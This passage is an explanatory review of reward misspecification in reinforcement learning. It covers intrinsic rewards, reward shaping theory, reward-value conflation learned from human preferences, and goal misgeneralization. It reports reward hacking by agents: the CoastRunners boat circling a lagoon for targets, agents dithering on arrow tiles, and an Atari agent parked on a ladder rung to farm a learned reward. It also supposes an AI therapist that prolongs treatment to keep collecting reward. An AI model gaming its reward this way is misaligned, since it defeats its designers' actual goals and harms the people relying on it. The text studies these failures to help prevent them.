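A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step when it is also thirsty, so it has an immediate reason to drink. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone included some penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, and performance peaked at 0.04. When the reward for relieving thirst was too high, the agent drank so often that it seldom ate. (The lower reward for being neither hungry nor thirsty looks odd, but the agent was so rarely free of hunger that the two lower numbers mattered less.)

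In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues put food in boxes that the agent had to open, and in one version no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself. The agent learned to open boxes while they were still empty and could eat as soon as the food arrived.

These rewards help because the learner is limited. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead an agent plans in a gridworld with three dead-end corridors, where a worm appears at the end of one corridor at a time. Reaching the worm can take eight steps, so an agent that plans fewer steps ahead may see no reward and wander at random. The researchers added a bonus for actions that the agent had not taken recently in its current position, which made it explore the corridors systematically.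 With the best weights, the bonus sometimes helped as much as planning two more steps ahead. It did not help an agent that could plan eight steps or more.

The effect was much larger when the agent could not see the worm from a distance. An agent rewarded only for eating caught about one worm in 116,000 steps, fewer than an agent that moved at random. The best reward function put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty. Those weights are badly wrong as a description of what the designer wanted, but the agent that used them caught a worm about every 13 steps. An agent that could remember where it had already looked caught one about every nine steps.

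Both teams found these reward functions by training many agents and scoring each one on the designer's true goal. A designer who cannot measure this goal would be unable to tell whether a distortion in the reward function is helpful or harmful.

Shang and colleagues worked out conditions for telling them apart in policy gradient training. In the simplest case, where the policy treats its options as unrelated, the push towards an option is

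probability of the option × (its reward − the current average reward)

Suppose the best option has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. At the start, the policy picks the best option with probability 0.01, the mediocre one with probability 0.3 and a bad one otherwise, so the average reward is −0.44. The push towards an option is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.3 × 1.24, or 0.37, for the mediocre option and 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.014, for the best. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre option and can stay there for a very long time. If the designer wrongly gives the mediocre option −1, the average falls to −0.98, and only the best option has a positive push.

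Shang and colleagues divide errors in the reward into three groups:

| Effect | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| Beneficial | A mediocre option gets a low reward, and the policy is more likely to pick it at the start than the best option. |
| Benign | The wrong reward is below the average at the start and the option is not the best one, or the policy hardly ever picks the option at the start. |
| Harmful | A bad option gets a higher reward than the best one, or it gets a middling reward and the policy is more likely to pick it at the start than the best option. |

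These are tendencies, and they depend on how the policy represents its options. If the mediocre option resembles the best one, learning to choose it can help the policy learn the best one, and setting its reward too low may not help. If the two are opposed, the delay gets worse and the policy may never reach the best option. The last kind of harm in the table is easy to miss because the best option still has the highest reward and the only effect is slower learning.

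The theory has a practical consequence for rewards that give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to write answers that met two requirements, such as starting with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions in which partial credit worked with unequal requirements and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

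This is consistent with the result from Hungry-Thirsty, where a small reward for relieving thirst helped. Singh and colleagues' best reward function gave a large reward only for eating, and made being both hungry and thirsty slightly worse than being only hungry. With a larger reward for relieving thirst, their agent also did only the easier half of the task.

### Correcting the weights by feedback

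People who cannot write down the right weights can often recognise bad behaviour. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) used this ability to correct faulty reward functions. Their first test is a five-by-five gridworld in which the agent can step forward or turn 90 degrees clockwise. It gets 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step forward and 0 for each turn. Walking to a goal four steps ahead returns −3 and turning on the spot returns 0, so the agent spins until time runs out. If each turn also gave −1, spinning would lose as much reward per move as walking, and the agent would do best to reach the goal and end the episode.

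The method, called ITERS, alternates between training and feedback. After every 20,000 steps of training, the program shows the user the ten episodes that score best under the current reward. The user marks a stretch of bad behaviour and explains what is wrong with it, in this case four turns in a row that leave the agent where it was. The program makes 10,000 variations of the marked stretch, in which it keeps the four turns and randomises everything else. It then trains a neural network to predict how often the user has marked behaviour of this kind, and uses the prediction as a penalty in the next round:

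new reward = written reward − λ · predicted number of marks

Repeated marks raise the penalty, so the user never has to state a weight. The correction has to change which policy is best, so potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best policy, would not help here.

With λ at 0.1, the agent needed an average of three marks to learn to walk to the goal about as well as one trained on the true reward. The user had to make so few marks because the agent always misbehaved in the same way. In a simulated warehouse whose written reward left out delivery costs, the method needed between four and five marks on average. On a simulated highway, where a car can change lanes too often in many different ways, it needed 123.

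Choosing λ brings back part of the original problem. In the gridworld, values of 0.01 and 0.05 were too weak to correct the behaviour within 50 rounds. A value of 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, perhaps because it also penalised the agent for good actions. The researchers found the best values for the warehouse (0.5) and the highway (2) by trial and error.

Gajcin and colleagues had not yet tried the method with people. The feedback came from a program that marked exactly the behaviour they had identified as wrong. A real user would first have to notice the fault in the ten episodes shown. This is easy when the agent spins on the spot, but harder when a reward function fails only in some layouts, as many did in Hungry-Thirsty.

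## The boat race: targets that pay again and again

A reward for the right thing can still go wrong if the agent can collect it repeatedly in the same place. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, from the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and get no points for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms.

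The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat hits them. It steered in a large circle and timed its movements to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

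### Laps and dithering

The gridworld version by Leike and colleagues is small enough to work out by hand. The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall, and every second cell is an arrow tile. The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise and loses 1 on every step. An episode lasts 100 steps. The hidden performance function measures the boat's clockwise distance around the track minus its anticlockwise distance.

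Suppose the boat starts in the cell before an arrow tile. A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrow tiles, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4. In 100 steps the boat completes 12.5 laps and enters 50 arrow tiles, for a return of 150 − 100 = 50. Alternatively, it can step onto the first arrow tile, step back, and repeat. Each round trip takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1, so 50 round trips also return 50. The hidden score is 12.5 laps for circling the track and zero for moving back and forth.

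Both policies also earn rewards in the same order, 2 and then −1 repeatedly, so discounting can't separate them either. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth is not an equally valid way to earn reward. It can't learn this from the reward. In their tests, A2C and Rainbow both learned to step back and forth instead of racing. The equal rewards don't explain why they settled on the worse policy, but stepping back and forth is probably easier to learn because it involves two cells instead of eight.

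It is tempting to conclude that the reward function overvalues the arrow tile. But if the designer changes the payment from 3 to some other number p, both policies return 50p − 100, and they still tie. The spacing of the tiles does make a difference:

| Arrow tiles on the track | Return from laps | Return from stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell | 200 | 50 |
| Every second cell, as in the test | 50 | 50 |
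| Every fourth cell | −25 | 50 |

The reward for entering an arrow tile is 3 in every row, and changing it to any other positive number would not change which policy does better in any row. The error is therefore in which events earn the reward. The agent earns as much for re-entering a tile after backing off as for entering it for the first time on a lap, though only the first entry is progress. CoastRunners resembles the bottom row, because circling in the lagoon earned more than racing.

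### Bonuses for progress

Designers often create this problem when they try to help an agent learn. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an untrained agent may never find it, so the designer adds smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In its article on specification gaming, DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward meant to guide the boat towards the finish.

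In an older example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal, as described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell used bicycle riding in a 1999 paper to illustrate how a bonus for each step towards a goal can teach an agent to circle instead, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) recount in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. If the rider is rewarded for every metre it moves towards the goal and not penalised for moving away, it can keep collecting reward by riding in circles, because part of each circle leads towards the goal.

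One response is to add only penalties to the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes a competition entry that had to make a simulated skeleton walk at a given velocity. The original reward barely penalized standing still, so agents stood still. The team raised that penalty and added others, such as for straight knees and crossed legs. They avoided bonuses because agents in their trials had pursued what they called "fake rewards". When only penalties are added, an agent can't earn more from repeating a loop of actions than it would under the original reward. Penalties can still change which policy is best, for example if the most efficient way to turn involves briefly crossing the legs.

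Another response is to give each bonus only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which route is best. If a target five steps off the course gives 12 points once, a boat that loses 1 point per step gains a net 2 points by making the round trip.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus that avoids both problems. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the usual reward plus

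F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus is simply the change in potential. An agent that moves from a potential of 3 to one of 6 earns 3, and if it goes back it loses 3. Around any closed loop, the gains and losses cancel.

The proof that the best policy stays the same adds up the bonuses over an episode of T steps. Discounting multiplies the first bonus by 1, the second by γ, the third by γ², and so on. The sum begins

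γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the policies' ranking is unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of bonus can guarantee this unless the designer knows something about the world's transitions and rewards.

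To apply this to the boat track, the designer first needs a reward that correctly describes the task. Suppose the boat earns 12 each time it crosses the finish line clockwise, loses 12 each time it crosses backwards, and still loses 1 per step. This reward is hard to learn from because an untrained agent has to make eight correct moves before it earns anything. The designer therefore adds a potential that starts at 0 just after the line and rises by 3 at each of the four arrow tiles, reaching 12 just before the line.

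The boat now earns a bonus of 3 for reaching the first arrow tile, as in the original game, but loses 3 if it steps back off. When it crosses the line, it earns 12 from the task and loses 12 because the potential falls back to 0. The bonuses therefore add up to zero over a full lap, leaving only the 12 from the task. The table gives the returns over 100 steps, with the potential set to zero at the end.

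| Reward function | Return from laps | Return from stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per arrow tile | 50 | 50 |
| 3 per arrow tile, plus shaping | 50 | 50 |
| 12 per lap | 44 | −100 |
| 12 per lap, plus shaping | 44 | −100 |

The episode ends after 100 steps, with the racing boat halfway through its thirteenth lap at a potential of 6. If the designer forgot to set the final potential to zero, the boat would keep 6 points for where it stopped. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, set the potential to zero both when episodes run out of time and when they end naturally. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the potential in place when time runs out, because in their tests discounting over 324 steps shrinks the leftover to about 4 percent of its size.

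### A wrong base reward

Adding shaping to the original arrow-tile reward makes no difference, as the second row of the table shows. By the theorem, shaping preserves whatever ranking the base reward already gives, even a bad one. Leike and colleagues write that one way to understand the boat race is that its reward is not potential-shaped. This explains well why dithering earns reward, but making the arrow rewards potential-based would not be enough. On their own, potential-based rewards give every policy the same return, so the boat would have no reason to race. Müller and Kudenko make the general point that the incentive to reach a goal must come from the original reward, because shaping cannot create it.

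The designer therefore has to know which part of the reward describes the task and which part is a hint. Knox and colleagues found that published reward functions for self-driving cars often mix the two. Some of them reward behaviour that usually goes with good driving, even though it is often easy to think of situations where it would be bad driving. Knox and colleagues also note that all the shaping techniques with guarantees require the designer to write the hints separately from the true reward.

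CoastRunners had no separate reward for finishing that shaping could have protected. OpenAI instead suggested ways to get a better base reward. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the course. People could also rate its episodes, and even a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could train on many games and infer the usual goal of a race, though it could also learn the wrong lessons from them. If most racing games penalize driving off the road only lightly, the agent might conclude that it matters little elsewhere.

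### When shaping fails in practice

Even with a correct base reward, the theorem only establishes which policy is best. It does not guarantee that an agent will find that policy sooner or behave well while looking for it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in two nine-by-nine gridworlds. In one, a wall with a single opening separates the agent from its goal. In the other, the barrier is a line of lava that ends the episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a square of cells around itself, seven by seven or five by five.

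The experiment compared an agent without hints to agents given one of three kinds of hint. Two of the hints were potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest open path. The third was a naive bonus that rewarded the agent for getting closer in a straight line but subtracted nothing when it moved away. The table gives the success rate averaged over training, from ten runs per entry.

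| Hint | Lava, wide view | Lava, narrow view | Wall, wide view | Wall, narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Naive bonus | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

The naive bonus reproduced the looping seen in the boat race. None of its 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode. They had collected about 11 points in bonuses by the time an episode timed out, compared with 2 to 2.5 for agents that timed out under the straight-line potential. Both hints used the same distances, so the difference came from the naive bonus's lack of deductions.

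A potential helped only when it pointed the right way. In the lava world, agents without hints mostly failed because they never found the opening. The shortest path leads through the opening, while the straight line often leads into the lava. In the wall world, agents without hints already did well, so there was little to gain. With the narrow view, the straight-line potential slowed learning there.

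Shaping also made the agents enter the lava more often early in training. Both potentials are −1 at the start and rise to 0 at the goal, but the potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends, including in the lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava therefore earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Dying is still never the best policy, because the bonuses add up to the same total however the episode ends, and only reaching the goal earns a task reward. But an agent that responds to immediate rewards has not learned this at first. In the first 500,000 training steps with the wide view, 53 percent of episodes ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 29 percent under the shortest-path potential and 22.5 percent without shaping.

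The low average for the shortest-path potential in the last column has a different cause. Three of those ten runs got stuck in loops and never learned, while the other seven did well. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of discounting. If the agent stays where the potential is −0.5, the bonus is 0.99 × (−0.5) + 0.5, or 0.005, so it gains a little on every step by standing still. They raised the potential by 1 everywhere except at the end of an episode, which turned this small gain into a small penalty, but two of ten new runs still failed, and why the runs fail remains unknown.

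Müller and Kudenko found that good hints can also fail when the learner starts with a bad guess about how good untried moves are. In a 25-by-25 grid, they gave a simple learner the best possible potential, the true value of every state. With this potential, the best move always earns exactly 0 and every other move earns less. If the initial guess is too high, every move the learner tries looks worse than expected, so it has to try them all, possibly several times. If the guess is too low, a poor move can look better than the untried ones, so the learner repeats it. With initial guesses of 1 or −1, the learner had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps, while a guess of 0 worked quickly.

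Adding the right constant to the potential corrects for a bad initial guess without changing which states the potential favours. But the constant cannot apply at the end of an episode, where the potential has to be zero. In one test with a reward of −1 per step, the correction created a large bonus for ending an episode anywhere, even by running out of time. In some runs, the agent then kept returning to the cell where an earlier episode had been cut off. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent solved the task reliably with only two of the constants tested.

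The 1999 theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed, but many newer methods revise their hints as the agent learns. Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of these adaptive methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and concludes that it is still unclear how the speed of these revisions relates to the stability of learning.

For some tasks, the main benefit of potential-based shaping may be that it makes the reward easier to tune. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary bonuses on a humanoid robot and found that it barely sped up learning, but the results depended much less on the size of the bonuses.

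## Keys and chests: means rewarded as if they were ends

A key is useful to an agent only while there is a chest left to open. If the agent keeps collecting keys after that, the reward function may be giving reward for keys as well as chests, which Marklund and colleagues call a conflation of reward and value. Alternatively, the reward function may give reward only for chests, but the agent may have learned to go after keys because every key in the training levels was useful. This is a case of goal misgeneralization. The first problem calls for correcting the reward function and the second for more varied training levels, and neither fix solves the other problem.

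### Value mixed into the reward

Marklund and colleagues study proxies that lie between the true reward and the value of a state:

proxy reward = (1 − β) · true reward + β · value

The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. For the can-collecting robot described earlier, such a proxy would give a small reward for sitting on the charger. Total reward can grow without limit in an endless run, so Marklund and colleagues compare policies by average reward per step and define value as the expected sum of future rewards after subtracting the best achievable average from each.

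The example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal −1, and the terminal goal a large reward, M. In the common state, an agent that tries to move on succeeds with probability ε. From the instrumental goal, it can stay or move to the terminal goal with certainty. From the terminal goal, it always returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one step in each of the others. It earns 99 per round of 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1, which an agent gets by staying at the instrumental goal. If we set the value of the common state at 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 97.06 and the terminal goal 99.03. The instrumental goal is almost as valuable as the terminal goal because it is one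 step away from a reward of 100.

| Degree of conflation | Proxy reward at the instrumental goal | Proxy reward at the terminal goal | Average proxy reward for going round | Average proxy reward for staying at the instrumental goal | True average of the policy the proxy favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | 99.99 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 99.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
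| 0.03 | 1.94 | 99.97 | 1.00 | 1.94 | −1 |
| 1 | 97.06 | 99.03 | 1.92 | 97.06 | −1 |

With 3 percent conflation, the proxy reward for the terminal goal is still about 50 times the reward for the instrumental one. But the agent can reach the terminal goal only about once in 102 steps, while it can collect 1.94 on every step by staying at the instrumental goal. Staying there is therefore the best policy under the proxy and the worst under the true reward. The best policy under the proxy switches at a β of about 0.0203.

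Marklund and colleagues proved that this happens for any fixed degree of conflation if M is large enough and ε small enough. The conditions in their proof are stricter than necessary. At 3 percent conflation, the proof requires M to be above 10,000, but in the example the failure already occurs at 100.

The example is so sensitive because the agent can seldom return to the state with high reward but can stay indefinitely in a state with high value and low reward. If ε were 0.5, a round would take four steps on average, and the agent would keep going round as long as the conflation stayed below about 58 percent. The theorem covers only this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complicated environments, but expect real proxies to be messier than an exact mixture of reward and value.

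### Value as a potential

Using value as a potential does no harm, because the shaping theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same. The agent is then rewarded for changing state rather than for being in a particular state. The table compares the two kinds of reward for the same three states, in expected amounts per step.

| What the agent does | True reward | Value paid as reward | True reward plus the change in value |
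|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries to leave the common state | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 97.06 | −1 |
| Moves on from the instrumental goal | −1 | 97.06 | 0.97 |
| Returns from the terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 | 0.97 |

When value is used as a potential, the agent receives a reward of 97.06 for reaching the instrumental goal and nothing extra for staying there. It loses the same amount when it returns to the common state. Every correct action has an expected reward of 0.97 and every wrong action has a lower one, so even an agent that considers only the next reward will act correctly.

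The last column equals 0.97 plus the advantage, which measures how far an action falls short of the best one. Marklund and colleagues point out that the exact advantage is therefore a safe reward function. They also cite 2024 experiments by Bradley Knox and colleagues, in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

### Why learned rewards contain value

A designer may deliberately reward means to speed up learning, as with the targets in the boat race. Programs that learn a reward function from people's choices can also reward means by mistake. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables, even though she might prefer a healthier ice cream.

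*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a similar objection to inverse reinforcement learning. It argues that the method recovers people's preferences, which reflect the total subjective value of an outcome, but wrongly treats them as the reward function that helped produce those preferences.

In the usual method, a person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The program treats the choice as depending on the sum of the rewards within each clip. But people also think about what will happen after the clip ends. A chess player will usually prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, though the player's only goal is to win.

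Suppose a person with accurate beliefs compares two clips from the three-state world. Both start at the instrumental goal, but the agent stays there in one and moves to the terminal goal in the other. If the person judges each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, the clip with the move scores higher by 99.03 − 97.06, or 1.97. In a standard model of choice, the person then picks that clip 88 percent of the time. The program treats this preference as a result of reward, so it estimates that the reward at the terminal goal is 1.97 higher than at the instrumental goal, when the true difference is 101.

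Marklund and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, a complete conflation of reward and value. In their example, if ε is 0.01, this leads to the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

### The top of the ladder

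The observed case comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), an agent that acts at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this and eight other games without showing them the score. The agents learned from an expert's demonstrations and from a reward model, a neural network trained on comparisons between clips. Marklund and colleagues describe how one of these agents reached the top rung of a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge and stayed there indefinitely. The key lay ahead, but completing the level would have ended the game, while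 the agent could keep collecting the learned reward for the top rung.

This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that human foresight causes the problem. In most of the experiments, apparently including this one, a program labelled the clips by the game's score and gave no credit for future points. Ibarz and colleagues offer another explanation for such loopholes. Each clip lasts about 1.7 seconds, and a comparison does not show which moment in a clip earned the points, so the reward model can give reward slightly too early, for example just before the agent reaches the key.

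The experiments with human labellers provide better evidence. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. An agent trained on these labels could sometimes gain by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. Labellers were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

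Agents persistently exploited the reward model only when the researchers froze a finished model and trained a new agent on it. If labelling continued during training, labellers could mark down the bad behaviour once it appeared often enough. This works in a game, where somebody can see that the agent is stuck, but labellers have to make a separate correction for each means that is rewarded as an end.

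Marklund and colleagues imagine a less obvious failure in an AI therapist that treats obsessive handwashing. Therapists often begin by asking a patient to hold off washing for a minute, then lengthen the interval. If the learned reward function gives credit for short intervals, the program can get more reward by repeating them than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave. A provider could fix that fault, but the program might then pursue another intermediate step in the same way.

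### Learning reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose learning two functions from the same choices. Their program scores a clip as

score = sum of rewards in the clip + value of its final state

and fits both the rewards and the values. It then trains the agent on the rewards alone. The values absorb the person's beliefs about the future, which do not have to be correct.

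They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through an outer wall and come out on the opposite side, and so valued every corner highly. The program recovered the same reward function from both people's choices. The program also works if people judge clips only by the rewards in them, because it can then learn a value of zero for every state.

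The method needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Ibarz and colleagues used at most 6,800 comparisons from the labeller per Atari game. Marklund and Van Roy made their test harder by excluding pairs of clips that ended in the same place. In such pairs the final values cancel out, so the program learns the rewards faster. The choices in their test came from the same formula that the program assumed, so it remains unclear how well the method separates reward from value in real people's choices.

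### Too many keys

An agent can also overvalue keys when the reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a maze game that Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent picks up any key it touches. Any key opens any chest, and both then disappear. The agent earns reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

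The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it noticed the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them.

Suppose a training maze has five keys and ten chests, and opening a chest gives a reward of 1. Every key opens a chest, so an agent that acts as if each key were worth 1 makes no mistake. In a maze with ten keys and five chests, the same agent overvalues five of the keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned the reward. Chests were so plentiful in training that it could concentrate on finding keys.

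By their account, goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach general skills and a proxy goal that correlates with the reward in training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common, so the outcome depends largely on which goal the network and learning algorithm are biased towards.

### Coins, corners and gems

In CoinRun, another of their games, the agent runs through a level full of obstacles and earns 10 for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. (Even without such levels, the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin had some influence.)

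Langosco and colleagues then examined the agent's two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of each state. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no detectable difference. When the researchers replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall, but the actor ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, because it had learned to move right.

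If a coin is always in one place, the agent can learn to seek the place instead of the coin. Two experiments with a mouse in a maze show how hard such ambiguities are to remove. In the first, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position within a region near the corner helped only a little until the region was quite large. In the second, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way.

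The preference for colour does not seem to be general. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes, each on one goal object or on two in succession. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes absent from training. Shape tended to influence these agents more than colour. The two studies used different objects and training, so we can't safely predict a new agent's preference from either result.

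Each agent's preferences were nonetheless orderly. Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed that the agent's choice between two objects depended on the difference between their scores. In about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents therefore behaved roughly as if every object had its own value, though the training reward had covered only one or two objects.

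These preferences also depended on the order of training. An agent was still attracted to features of its first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about what was new in the second. For example, an agent trained on a black cross and then a red cross may continue to look for crosses and give little weight to red. The second stage of training in these runs gave the agent no reason to avoid the first goal, so the runs don't test whether a designer can remove an unwanted preference.

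### Training on the worst levels

A designer has to know that the coin's position matters before deciding to move it in some training levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that finds the levels that reveal a wrong goal without this knowledge. Their method uses regret, which is the difference between the return of the best policy for a level and the agent's own return.

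Ordinary training aims for the highest average return. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can produce such a mouse. Minimax-regret training instead evaluates the mouse on the levels where its regret is highest, where it may lose almost all of the possible return. A level-selecting program called an adversary keeps giving the mouse these levels until the mouse learns to follow the cheese.

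Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within a given margin of the best possible result by this standard is also within that margin of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes an adversary that always finds the highest regret. The practical versions store levels with high estimated regret and repeatedly train the agent on them. The most advanced, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to these levels.

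In the new version of keys and chests used to test the methods, most training levels had three keys and ten chests, while the revealing levels had ten keys and three chests. Ordinary training produced agents that put too much effort into keys until about 10 percent of the levels were revealing, whereas 2 percent had been enough in CoinRun. With exact calculations of regret, ACCEL worked even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

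Exact regret is seldom available, however. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in a level minus its current average return. If an agent has never opened more than one of the three chests in a level, and still opens one, its estimated regret is 0, even though it is missing two chests. The adversary then has no reason to keep the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training.

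The adversary is also limited to levels it can find or create. In the main experiments, its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one, so it could not help when training contained no revealing levels. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent the failure even in that case.

The method also assumes that the reward function is correct in the unusual levels. If the reward function rewards collecting useless keys, an agent that ignores them has high regret, and the adversary will train it to collect them.

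### Telling the two errors apart

Suppose an agent in a maze with ten keys and five chests has time for only one of two plans. It can collect five keys and open all five chests, or collect all ten keys and open only three chests. The table gives the return for each plan under a correct reward function and under one that also rewards collecting keys.

| Reward function | Five keys, five chests | Ten keys, three chests |
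|---|---|---|
| 1 per chest | 5 | 3 |
| 1 per chest and 0.5 per key | 7.5 | 8 |

An agent that collects all ten keys could have been trained on either reward function. Its behaviour in training would not show which one, because in a maze with five keys and ten chests, both favour taking every key and opening five chests. An observer who knows the reward function can calculate how well the unwanted behaviour scores on it. Langosco and colleagues distinguish a misspecified reward, under which that behaviour scores well, from goal misgeneralization, under which it scores badly.

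An observer who cannot read the reward function but can continue the training can also test the reward by training the agent on mazes with more keys than it needs. A correct reward gives the agent a reason to stop collecting extra keys, while a reward for the keys themselves strengthens the habit. The test can fail if the agent explores too little to discover the better plan.

Looking inside the agent is less conclusive. A critic trained on the correct reward can still give keys a high value, and in CoinRun the critic's estimates did not match what the actor pursued. Langosco and colleagues proposed a statistical test of whether an agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or a fixed set of reactions. In a small gridworld, it correctly distinguished agents that competently pursued the wrong goal from incompetent ones. The test cannot show where the wrong goal came from, and the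 calculation becomes impractical in larger worlds.

Whether goal misgeneralization counts as misspecification depends on what the specification includes. If the designer never moves the coin, the agent has no evidence that the coin matters more than the end of the level, so one could call the reward function and the training levels together an incomplete specification. But CoinRun's reward function gives 10 points for the coin wherever it is, whereas Lavaland's assigned lava the wrong value. Keeping the terms separate is more useful, because misspecification requires a new reward function and goal misgeneralization requires different training.

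A learned reward model can itself generalize wrongly, which gives an agent trained on it a misspecified reward. If the clips used to train the model come only from mazes with too few keys, it may learn to reward keys even if every label was correct.

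## Tomatoes and dirt: rewarding how objects look

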